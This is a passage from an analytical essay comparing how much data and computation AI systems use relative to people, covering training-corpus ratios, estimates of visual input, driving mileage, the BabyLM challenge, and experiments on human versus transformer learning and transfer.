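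The table uses 10^15 FLOPs a second for the brain, with the ratios for 10^17 and 10^13 in brackets. If the brain's abilities required 10^21 FLOPs a second, which Carlsmith doesn't rule out, an H100 would have a millionth of the brain's throughput and the whole data centre a tenth. The chip figures are peak rates, which real programs rarely reach. The human figure for sequential output is for a typist writing two words a second.

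| What is compared | Machine | Brain or person | Machine-to-brain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate against peak firing rate | A100: 1.41 billion ticks a second | 200 spikes a second | 7 million |
| Clock rate against average firing rate | A100: 1.41 billion ticks a second | 0.1 to 2 spikes a second | 700 million to 14 billion |
| Sequential output, standard service | GPT-5.6 Sol: 40 words a second | 2 words a second | 20 |
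| Sequential output, fast service | GPT-5.6 Sol: 560 words a second | 2 words a second | 280 |
| Sequential output, small model wired into a chip | Llama 3.1 8B: 12,750 words a second | 2 words a second | 6,400 |
| Throughput per chip | H100: 10^15 FLOPs a second | 10^15 FLOPs a second | 1 (0.01 to 100) |
| Throughput per wafer-sized chip | CS-4 wafer: 2.5 × 10^17 FLOPs a second | 10^15 FLOPs a second | 250 (2.5 to 25,000) |
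| Throughput per data centre | 100,000 H100s: 10^20 FLOPs a second | 10^15 FLOPs a second | 100,000 (1,000 to 10 million) |

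## How much more data do AI systems use than people?

A leading language model trains on roughly 250,000 times as many words as a child hears by about the age of 12. If what the child sees also counts as data, some estimates put the child's total at several times the model's and others at far less, depending on how and where one measures vision. Self-driving cars have driven hundreds of thousands of times as far as a learner driver does. Counting the learner's earlier experience as data greatly shrinks that gap but doesn't close it.

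### Counting words

Estimates of how many words people hear agree fairly well. The LessWrong essay on sample efficiency cites Gilkerson and colleagues (2017), who estimated that children between 2 months and 4 years old hear a few million words a year from adults. At that rate, a 12-year-old would have heard tens of millions. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, round the total up to 100 million by age 13. Frank (2023) gives a soft upper bound of a million words a month, or 60 million by age 5 and about 200 million by age 20.

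In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel also estimates about 200 million by adulthood, assuming that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour. He counts tokens rather than words, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the hourly rate. *AI Learning Efficiency* gets 105 million words by age 4, but this assumes 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, which its author calls ludicrously high. Frank's upper bound for the same age is 48 million.

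For models, the developers of open systems publish exact figures. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion tokens for the larger of two Chinese models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes four models that trained on the same 22 trillion tokens and a larger one that trained on 15.1 trillion. Taking DeepSeek's figure and 100 million words for a child:

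33 trillion tokens × 0.75 words per token ≈ 25 trillion words

25 trillion words ÷ 100 million words = 250,000

Other reasonable choices make the ratio a few times larger or smaller. It is about 80,000 for 22 trillion tokens and 200 million words, and 500,000 for 33 trillion tokens and 50 million words.

Published ratios vary more than this. The LessWrong essay puts the ratio at roughly 10,000, but its own figures of 100 million words for a person and tens of trillions of tokens for a model imply something closer to 100,000. Patel says the ratio is close to a million, which would require a corpus of about 200 trillion tokens. No corpus in these reports is close to that size, but many companies keep theirs secret, so he may be right about some models.

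The choice of which tokens to count matters less. About 10 trillion of *K2-Horizon*'s 22 trillion pretraining tokens are synthetic, meaning that other models generated them. Excluding them would still leave 90,000 times a child's 100 million words. Developers also split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens by its own method, but the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens by the methods of comparable models. A difference of about 20% hardly affects a ratio in the hundreds of thousands.

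A bigger problem is that the ratio measures how much text companies choose to use, which isn't necessarily how much a network needs. According to Frank, GPT-3, released in 2020, trained on 500 billion tokens, less than 4,000 times a child's total. DeepSeek's corpus is 66 times larger than GPT-3's. The research group Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. The ratio is growing because companies add text to improve their models, not because networks are becoming worse learners. The models also learn things that no child does, such as dozens of programming languages. As with MuZero's 20 billion frames, the total doesn't show when the learner reached a particular standard. Researchers can find that out by training networks on child-sized amounts of text, as BabyLM's entrants do.

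### Adding what a child sees

Children learn words while looking at, touching and hearing the things that the words describe. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that this makes a count of words misleading, because a small child takes in far more data than any language model. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out his calculation, which covers the first four years of life and counts only vision:

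16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic-nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

LeCun assumed the model was trained on 10^13 tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. By his estimate, the child has more than 50 times as much data. He concluded that text is too scarce and carries too little information for a machine to learn how the world works from it.

The weakest number here is the 10 bytes per fibre. Each fibre of the optic nerve comes from a ganglion cell in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch, McLean and colleagues measured how much information these cells send. They showed guinea-pig retinas videos that imitated natural movement and recorded the cells' spikes with electrodes. Different types of cell sent between 6 and 13 bits a second on average. They estimated that all 100,000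 ganglion cells together send about 875,000 bits a second, or nearly 9 bits a second per cell. A human retina has about a million ganglion cells, so they estimated that it sends roughly as much as an Ethernet connection, about 10 million bits a second.

That is 10 bits per fibre, an eighth of what LeCun assumed. The LessWrong essay makes two further corrections. The two eyes see largely the same scene, so together they supply perhaps 1.2 times as much information as one eye, not twice as much. Text corpora have also grown since LeCun's estimate. The table applies these changes in turn, using DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens as the newer corpus. A terabyte is 10^12 bytes.

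| Change to the calculation | Child's vision | Model's text | Vision ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's figures, age 4 | 1,150 terabytes | 20 terabytes | 58 |
| 10 bits per fibre, not 10 bytes | 144 terabytes | 20 terabytes | 7 |
| Allow for overlap between the eyes | 86 terabytes | 20 terabytes | 4 |
| Use a 2026 corpus | 86 terabytes | 66 terabytes | 1.3 |
| Continue to age 12 | 300 terabytes | 66 terabytes | 4.5 |
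| Count the text's information, not its storage | 300 terabytes | 16.5 terabytes | 18 |

The table includes the last row because Koch and colleagues measured information, while 2 bytes per token is the disk space a token takes up. English carries about one bit of information per character, so a four-character token carries about 4 bits, a quarter of its stored size. The essay assumes a corpus of 40 trillion tokens and gets 4 and 15 for the last two rows.

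LeCun has lowered his estimate. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he now puts both the internet's text and a four-year-old's visual experience at about 10^14 bytes. His original calculation gives the same figure for the child if each fibre carries 1 byte a second.

Even the modest surplus in the table is uncertain. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, but neighbouring cells send some of the same information, so their total probably overstates what the eye sends. The estimates also rely on measurements of animal cells, not human ones, and other animal experiments give very different rates. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea-pig cells, but only about 2 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots. Flashing spots are a poor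 substitute for ordinary sight, but at 2 bits a second per fibre, a four-year-old would have taken in only about a quarter as many bytes as the newer text corpus contains.

The place of measurement matters far more. *The restless brain* gives about 10^10 bits a second reaching the retina, 10^6 leaving it and 10^4 arriving in the main input layer of the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process vision. Over LeCun's 16,000 hours, these rates produce very different totals:

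- 72,000 terabytes at the front of the retina, over 1,000 times the stored size of DeepSeek's corpus
- 7 terabytes at the optic nerve, about a ninth of it
- 0.07 terabytes at the visual cortex, about a thousandth of it

The figure for the optic nerve is a tenth of the one that Koch and colleagues suggest. Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10^9 bits a second, which far exceeds a typist's output, also applies to a stage before the optic nerve. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that they multiplied 6 million cone cells in one eye by about 270 bits a second each. The cortex can't learn from detail that the retina has already discarded, so measurements at the optic nerve or beyond are fairer for judging how much data the brain learns from. By those measurements, people receive anywhere from modestly more data than AI systems to far less.

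Including sight makes the comparison even harder, because no rule determines how many tokens a second of sight is worth. Patel thinks that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, far fewer than a large model reads. A total of 100 billion, which is within his range, works out to about 260 tokens for each waking second over 18 years. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* counts 5 bytes as one token and arrives at 31,728 trillion tokens by age 30, over 300,000 times as many. Its author describes this estimate as high and easy to compress.

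### Blind and deafblind people

Steven Byrnes and Patel both point out that people who have never seen are not at a great disadvantage, as they should be if the abundance of visual data explained human intelligence. Byrnes writes that people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are basically as capable as everyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He recalls that vision makes up over 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together over 99.5%, though he hadn't checked these figures and says the method of calculating them is controversial.

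If Byrnes's 99% is right, a sighted 12-year-old who has taken in 300 terabytes through the eyes has received only about 3 through the other senses. A blind child of the same age would then have no surplus over DeepSeek's corpus, having received less than a twentieth of its stored size, or about a fifth of its information. The blind child would still have heard about as many words as a sighted child, so the ratio of 250,000 would remain, with little other sensory data to offset it.

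The LessWrong essay, however, guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position might together add as much data as vision. A blind child would then still get half the data, and learning well from half is much less remarkable than learning well from 1%. Neither guess is based on a measurement of all the senses. Deafblind people are a stronger case because they lack hearing too, but Byrnes doesn't say whether he means people who were deafblind from birth. Those who lost their sight or hearing later had some ordinary experience to learn from.

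Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, and that this is still enough for full general intelligence. He gives no count, and the claim is doubtful for a child whose family signs all day. It is more plausible for deaf children who meet few fluent signers, but whether they reach full general intelligence would then need checking too.

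LeCun agrees with a related complaint, that video mostly repeats itself, but argues that self-supervised learning needs this repetition. In self-supervised learning, a program predicts one part of its data from another, such as the next frame of a video from the frames before it. It can learn only where the parts are related. A screen of random dots contains a lot of information in the technical sense, but no part of it helps to predict any other.

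Redundancy could also explain why blind people do so well. A blind child can learn by touch that a cup is hollow, and by ear that it breaks when it falls, so losing 99% of the bytes may mean losing much less than 99% of what there is to learn. But if most of what the eyes send is repetitive or duplicates the other senses, a sighted child also receives much less than 300 terabytes of new information. This weakens the original argument, which counts every byte when comparing the child with a model.

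Byrnes also objects that the totals in the table leave out the pictures that models train on. Many leading models learn from images as well as text. In *Kimi K3*, Diogenes and Oratis describe a Chinese model with 2.78 trillion parameters that works with both, and whose vision component learned from scratch. Byrnes doesn't know how many bytes such data would add but guesses that it is a lot. A billion pictures of 100 kilobytes each would take up 100 terabytes, slightly more than the corrected figure for a four-year-old's vision. We should therefore compare a sighted person with a model whose images are counted, and a blind person with a model trained only on text. The second comparison is cleaner, and in it the person learns from less data.

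### Learning to drive

Driving avoids some of these difficulties, because people and machines learn the same task, largely by sight. A teenager needs 20 to 30 hours of practice. The LessWrong essay reports that Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and that Tesla's customers had covered 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, those distances come to 6.7 million and 333 million hours. A 16-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has been awake for about 93,000 hours.

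| Fleet | Hours on the road | Compared with 30 hours of practice | Compared with practice plus 16 years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 220,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 333 million | 11 million times | 3,600 times |

Patel says that a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude remains after counting those 16 years. That matches Tesla's mileage but not Waymo's, where the gap is under two orders of magnitude. Counting all 16 years also makes the gap look smaller, since most of childhood has nothing to do with roads.

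However, fleet mileage is only a rough guide to training data. Many of these miles come from cars carrying passengers with software that already works, and a company doesn't have to train on all of them. But Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, which the table leaves out. The standard of performance differs too. After 30 hours a teenager is a beginner, while a driverless taxi has to handle rare emergencies with nobody at the wheel, and rarer events take more miles to encounter.

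The computers in the cars may also increase the need for data. Larger networks generally need fewer samples to reach the same loss, but the network that steers a car has to fit on the car's computer. According to the essay, Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion heavily compressed parameters. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, nearly 5,000 times as many if each synapse counts as one parameter. The essay suggests that the small size of these networks is a major reason they need so many miles of driving. Waymo (2026) describes using large "teacher" models to train smaller "student" models for its onboard computers. It also prefers to let data determine what is relevant and to avoid what it calls "brittle human priors", so some of its need for data comes from a design choice.

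To make the comparison with a human learner fair, Byrnes would give the machine 18 years of simulated childhood before its 30 hours of driving practice. He argues that no known algorithm could learn to drive this way, because nobody has done it even though it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. He also rejects the explanations that the resulting network would be too big for a car or too expensive to train.

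The essay's author does think that size is a major obstacle. He gives the enlarged game-playing program a 60% chance of success, but it would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer. He also doubts that raising a machine this way would be easier than the companies' approach, which would explain why nobody has tried it. But he concedes that researchers still lack a few necessary algorithmic ideas, especially for training a world model that keeps learning and transfers to new situations. He expects the missing ideas to resemble existing methods and to need more computation, whereas Byrnes expects something quite different.

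Byrnes has the better case on the narrower question of whether today's algorithms can do it, since even his critic thinks something is missing. A shortage of experience can't be the reason, because eighteen years of waking life is about 105,000 hours, and Waymo's fleet has spent more than 60 times as long on the road.

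## What happens when people and networks learn from the same data?

Researchers can compare learners more directly by giving a network about as much experience as a child, an adult or an animal gets, and testing both. Networks trained on a child's quantity of text come close to adults on common points of grammar, but they do badly on some rarer constructions and score barely above chance on everyday knowledge. In experiments with new material, networks can learn much as people do, and sometimes sooner. They are worse than people at using what they have learned when the question or the setting changes.

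### A child's quantity of text

The BabyLM competition has run every year since 2023. In its two main tracks, entrants train a model from scratch on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a further track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants may choose their own text, but the organisers also supply some. The 100-million-word version of the supplied text contains 29 million words of transcribed conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). Most of the rest is adult conversation.

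The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, scored 81.2% after training on 10 million words and 86.1% after 100 million, according to *GPT or BERT* (2024). *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) puts the higher score within 2.5 points of people's.

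The gap depends on which human score one uses. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, explain that the usual figure measures how well 20 paid evaluators did individually, each judging 335 pairs. Pooling their answers removes most careless slips and gives 96%, ten points above GPT-BERT. The pooled figure is probably the better guide to what English speakers know. Bazin and colleagues also argue that it is fair to compare the models with adults, because studies suggest that children process sentences like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

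*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) concludes that high BLiMP scores reflect genuine grammatical generalisations, after considering whether BLiMP is a poor measure of linguistic ability. Harder tests suggest that those generalisations are limited. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", the verb of the main clause, rather than "is", which comes first. Children learn this rule even though they rarely hear sentences that would teach it. Networks trained on conversations with children did not reliably follow it. On a test made up of such constructions, a model with the GPT-2 design scored 65% after 10 million words. Its results on forming questions were hardly above chance, and no better after 50 million words.

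The models' everyday knowledge is weaker still. The table shows the range of scores for ten leading 2026 models trained on 10 million words, from Yang, Zhu and colleagues' *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). It also shows the scores of a model trained on 100 million words, from *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

| Test | Task | Guessing | Ten models, 10 million words | SubSegDeBERTa, 100 million words |
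|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence | 50% | 67–73% | 78% |
| Entity Tracking | Work out where things are after several moves | 20% | 17–29% | 22% |
| GlobalPIQA | Judge everyday physical actions | 37.5% | 36–41% | 40% |

In a fourth test, EWoK, the model chooses which of two statements makes sense in a given context, so guessing scores 50%. The best entry in 2024 reached 58.4%. The 2026 record in the 100-million-word track, held by a model from *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026), is still below 60%. The organisers suggested in 2024 that the text might not contain this knowledge, or that current networks learn the form of language more easily than facts about the world.

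Children learn many of those facts by looking at things and handling them, but adding pictures to the training text has not so far helped models. Three teams entered the 2024 track for text and images, and none beat the organisers' baseline models. The organisers think models may take shortcuts that use only the text or only the images. They also accept that the ready-made image data they supplied may have held the entrants back.

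### What made the small models better

Changes to the training task have helped most. A GPT-style model predicts each word from the words before it, while a BERT-style model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In the comparison by Bazin and colleagues, a BERT-style model trained on 10 million words scored 80% on BLiMP, and a GPT-2 model trained on 100 million scored 75%. The BERT-style model therefore needed at most a tenth as much text to reach 75%. Some of that advantage may have come from extra computation, because the early contests let entrants train on their text as many times as they liked.

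GPT-BERT trains on both tasks at once. One of the 2025 winners also adjusted which words to hide during training, concentrating on those the model predicted poorly. Brasoveanu and colleagues changed the network itself, so that it handles the relations between words separately from the words themselves. They based this on the finding that seven-month-old infants who have heard sounds in an ABA pattern can recognise the pattern in new sounds. The new design improved the network's grammar scores and mattered more than the change they made to the training task.

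Making the training data more like a child's has helped surprisingly little. Many entrants have sorted their text from easy to hard, without consistent gains. Two GPT-2 models were each trained on 4.3 million words, one from conversations with children and the other from Wikipedia, and had the same BLiMP score. Bazin and colleagues conclude that networks and children learn differently, because the kind of language around a child should affect a good model of the child. Some developmental researchers doubt that speech aimed at children matters so much. Bazin and colleagues reply that the share of speech of any kind in the training data should then matter, but it has no consistent effect either.

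Rereading a sentence adds computation but no new sample, and it did help. The 2024 entries that used more computation scored higher, and one team got its best results from 72 passes through the data. The organisers had argued that people also return to their memories, though Bazin and colleagues object that they gave no evidence that this is equivalent to repeated training. Since 2025, entrants have been limited to ten passes, or a billion words of reading in the larger track, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the contest still sets no limit on FLOPs.

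Under the new limit, the 2025 results showed no strong link between computation and score in the two main tracks. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat the retrained versions of GPT-BERT on language tasks. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best English BLiMP score of 80.75% on the 2026 leaderboard at the time of writing, about five points below the 2024 winner. The limit on repetition probably explains part of the fall, but the organisers have rewritten their testing software since 2024, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

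An AI system did much of the work behind the model that led the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026. Yang and colleagues describe how this system, the Qiushi Engine, searched the literature, designed and ran experiments, and used the findings to train a better model. It found, for example, that a model learns to use earlier information in a passage only if the nearby words don't give the answer away, so it hid more of those clues. The resulting model averaged 42.25 over nine tests, against 41.80 for the best model from another team. This is a small example of the indirect route that Bostrom proposed, in which a machine uses its speed to find a learning method that needs less data.

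### Seeing what a newborn sees

Some vision networks learn from about as little data as an animal does. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, compared newborn chicks with vision transformers, image networks with the same basic design as language models. They raised the chicks in bare chambers containing a single object, then rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine and recorded what a chick walking around inside would see. The transformers trained on these recordings without labels, using the fact that views close together in time usually show the same thing. Both the chicks and the transformers could then recognise the object from new angles.

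The two learners were unusually well matched because neither had seen anything outside the chamber. The result is evidence against the idea that such networks always need more data than brains do. But it covers only one basic skill, and the chick also started with whatever evolution had built into its brain.

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong et al., 2024) describes a network that learned from 61 hours of video and the words spoken during it. A camera on the child's head recorded the video between the ages of 6 and 25 months, capturing about 1% of the child's waking hours. Given a word and four pictures taken from the videos, the network chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67%. With pictures of objects from outside the child's home,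 the network trained on the child's video did only modestly better than chance. It had learned a good deal from its samples but generalized less well than a toddler, who can usually apply a known word such as "ball" to a ball in a shop.

### Learning a rule or memorising the answers

Adults and networks can respond to training data in similar ways. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) report a series of experiments with 530 people. Each participant saw a picture in the middle of a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, and had to choose the digit that went with the central picture. The right answer was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. Nobody explained this rule, but participants were told after each attempt whether they were right.

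Participants could succeed by discovering the three-step rule or by remembering which digit went with which picture. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield varied how often the pictures repeated over 150 training trials. One group saw a new picture in the middle every time, while the group at the other extreme saw the same picture in 139 of the 150 trials. The participants then took two tests without feedback. The first used new pictures, so only the rule would work. The second used familiar pictures but removed the match from the ring, so only memory would work.

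| Training | New pictures (rule needed) | Familiar pictures (memory needed) |
|---|---|---|
| People, all pictures different | 86% | 7% |
| People, mostly one picture | 17% | 97% |
| Transformers, all examples different | about 100% | about 10% |
| Transformers, mostly one example | about 10% | about 100% |

A guess among ten possible digits is right 10% of the time. People and transformers switched from using the rule to using memory at about the same degree of repetition. When half the trials were varied and half repetitive, 34% of the people and about 62% of the transformers managed to use both the rule and memory.

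The order of training affected only people. Those who saw the varied trials first were better at the rule than those who saw the repetitive ones first, and they remembered the pictures just as well. The transformers forgot their first strategy while learning the second.

The experiment compares how the mix of examples affects learning in people and transformers, so it doesn't show that the two learn from equally little data. The people had 120 to 150 trials, while each transformer trained for 5,000 steps on batches of 128 examples, or 640,000 examples, more than 4,000 times as many. That ratio isn't a fair measure of efficiency, because the transformers were tiny and started from random parameters, whereas the people could already recognise pictures and count round a circle, and knew from the instructions that there was a rule to find.

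### Facts in the parameters and facts in the prompt

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, found a much larger difference. They invented rankings of five famous Americans by their skill at chess, always placing Einstein and Elvis Presley second and fourth, in either order. People and language models learned from eight true-or-false statements, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Presley", which compared only neighbours in the ranking. The names in each pair always came in the same order. The test then covered every pair in both orders, including pairs that had never appeared together.

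Of 72 people, 54 learned the statements well enough to continue. They had 20 rounds of practice and on average passed 90% after ten. Three language models, each with about 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned on the same statements, took 35 rounds to pass 90%, though they eventually reached 100%. On the final test, people scored 90% when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most would expect, and 86% when it didn't. The fine-tuned models scored 79% and 73%. They answered every practised statement correctly, but did no better than guessing when the names came in the opposite order.

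The same models did better with in-context learning, where the statements stayed in their input. They passed 90% on the practised statements within two rounds, well ahead of people, but still fell short of people on the final test, mainly on questions that required combining several statements. When Han and McClelland gave one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, only the statements relevant to each question, its accuracy rose to a level comparable with people's. When they gave it the ranking as a single line, it answered almost perfectly.

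Many participants had worked out such a line for themselves. More than half reported keeping a ranking in mind while they learned, and those who did scored about ten points higher than the others. The models were able to use a good summary of the facts but didn't produce one during training. Han and McClelland tested models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models that reason at length may produce such summaries more often without being asked when the facts are in the prompt, but that wouldn't by itself change what fine-tuning stores.

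The two results are compatible because one experiment gave networks the facts in their input, while the other required them to store the facts in their parameters. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's transformers could apply the three-step rule to new pictures because the ring was in the input, and they had learned a general way of reading it from hundreds of thousands of varied examples. Han and McClelland's models had to store the facts, and they saw the same eight statements 75 times. Such heavy repetition led the transformers in the other experiment to memorise. A network can answer a practised statement without storing the fact in a form that also works in reverse.

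This happens to people too, as most of those who trained mainly on one picture never found the rule. But a picture of a cat doesn't suggest "three steps clockwise", whereas anyone who understands "better than" already knows that "A is better than B" means "B is worse than A". People in the chess experiment applied that knowledge as they learned. The in-context results show that the fine-tuned models had it too, but fine-tuning didn't use it.

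### Taking knowledge to a new setting

Learning well in one setting doesn't guarantee an advantage in the next. Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Before Generalizing*, tested this with OpenLock, a virtual room with a door and seven levers. The player has 30 attempts to find all three combinations that open the door. Each attempt consists of two lever moves and a try at the door. In some rooms one lever unlocks any of three others, while in the rest any of three levers unlocks the same final one. The player has to discover the arrangement by trial and error.

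Earlier experiments had shown that programs trained only by trial and error did very badly at this, even with vast amounts of practice. Language models did much better. In the text version, people found all three combinations 65% of the time, and all four models that Xiang and colleagues tested succeeded at least as often. People averaged 20.7 attempts, compared with about 16 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.1 for Gemini 3 Flash, which always succeeded. Models usually did worse with pictures than with text. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 100% to 39% in one type of room and from 67% to 10% in the other.

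Xiang and colleagues then gave the models the solutions to an earlier room with the same arrangement but different lever positions. They compared the effect with results from people who had moved between similar rooms.

| Player | Attempts without earlier room | Attempts with earlier room | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 18% |
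| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | −10% |

Only the savings for people and Gemini were statistically reliable. People benefited straight away, finding their first combination in 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0. No model found its first combination in reliably fewer attempts, but Gemini found its second in 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3. It seems to have needed one success in the new room before it could apply the old solutions.

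Xiang and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in kind, and that more scale or data won't remove the difference. Four models are too few to support that conclusion, especially now that newer versions have replaced them. Gemini had less to gain from earlier experience, because it found its first combination in 4.8 attempts without any help, slightly faster than people who knew a similar room. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the models only read about the earlier room. The experiment does show that a learner can need fewer samples than people do on a task and still benefit less from related experience.

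Counting attempts shows differences that a pass mark would hide. ARC-AGI-3, which tests how AI systems cope with unfamiliar tasks, uses the same idea in its interactive games. The system receives no instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people.

Claire Stevenson and colleagues used letter puzzles as a simpler test of transfer, giving them to children aged 7 to 9, adults and four leading language models, the University of Amsterdam reports. If "ab" changes to "ac", for instance, "gh" should change to "gi". Later puzzles used the same rules with the Greek alphabet and an invented alphabet of symbols. Children averaged 67% and the models 34%, and the models sometimes fell below 20% with the symbols. Stevenson explains that even young children understand an alphabet as an ordered sequence, so they can apply the same rule to different characters. The study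 appeared in early 2026 and its models are now old, so its scores are a poor guide to today's best systems.

### Learning, transfer and reliability

Learners can differ in three separate ways: how much they get from each sample, how far they can generalize what they have learned, and how reliably they apply it. Han and McClelland's fine-tuned models remembered their eight statements better than people did, but failed when the names swapped places. Gemini learned its way around a single room faster than people did, but made less use of what it had learned in an earlier room. The ratio of a model's training text to a child's is not direct evidence about either result, because it compares only the amounts of data.

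A model can be unreliable even when it plainly has the necessary knowledge. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right on repeated tries and on close variants.

A drop of that size doesn't require a deep failure of understanding. If a model had a 97% chance of being right on each try, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all five tries right only 86% of the time. People make slips too, so a fair comparison would score them by the same rule. Kelly and colleagues also built their questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, which makes the set harder for models than a random selection of easy questions.

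However, 73% of the mistakes were in visual perception, which fits the trouble that most models had with OpenLock's pictures. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with visual questions than with text, presumably because more reasoning can't recover a detail that the model misread.

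## Why do people need fewer examples?

People need fewer examples largely because they already know a lot that is relevant to the task. Some of that knowledge comes from earlier experience and some from evolution, although the genome is far too small to hold the contents of a trained brain. Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because a language model trained on trillions of words still needs a great deal of data to learn each new skill. People can also remember an event after one exposure, replay it at rest, and choose what to find out next. None of this depends on fast neurons. A faster chip would mainly help with replay, which takes computation but no new samples.

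### Hiding what players know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps players by altering a game so that the knowledge no longer helped. In the original game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and reaches a door. Players got no instructions, and no reward until the end. Most of the altered versions changed only the graphics, so the shortest route to the door stayed the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

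| What the researchers changed | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Background hides which surfaces the player can use | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects look like something else, such as spikes like ice cream | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Background hides surfaces, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
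| Objects look like plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

General assumptions mattered more than specific ones. Players did fairly well when they couldn't recognise a key, but much worse when they couldn't tell which things were objects. With every visual cue hidden, they wandered almost at random. Many gave up, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route.

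To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a program on a smaller version of the game. Hiding the objects, their meaning or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program. But it took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network has a built-in tendency, or prior, to treat similar patterns in the same way.

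The experiment doesn't account for the whole gap between people and programs. In another small game, people needed about 3,000 action inputs, or just under a minute, while the program needed about 4 million, over 1,300 times as many. Hiding the visual cues in the larger game slowed people elevenfold, to 20 minutes. At 3,000 inputs a minute, that is about 60,000 inputs, still far fewer than the program needed for the small game, which was easier. But people could still use other knowledge, since objects fell downwards and the left arrow moved the figure left. The researchers also made a version without these familiar rules, and found it extremely hard to finish even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

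Prior knowledge can also mislead. In one game with hidden rewards, 30 people assumed the aim was to reach a princess and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Building the knowledge into a program

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the opposite approach and gave a program, EMPA, some of the knowledge that people have. EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture. It assumes that objects come in types, that a collision between two types always has the same effect, and that the player wins or loses when some type of object runs out. It finds the rules that best explain what has happened so far, then plans by simulating possible moves under those rules.

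Even under these assumptions, EMPA can describe more than 3.6 × 10^37 different games with only ten types of object. But if each yes-or-no answer halved the number of games that remained, about 125 answers would be enough to identify the right one, so a good learner needn't play for long.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. The score rewarded both winning levels and winning them quickly:

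learning efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

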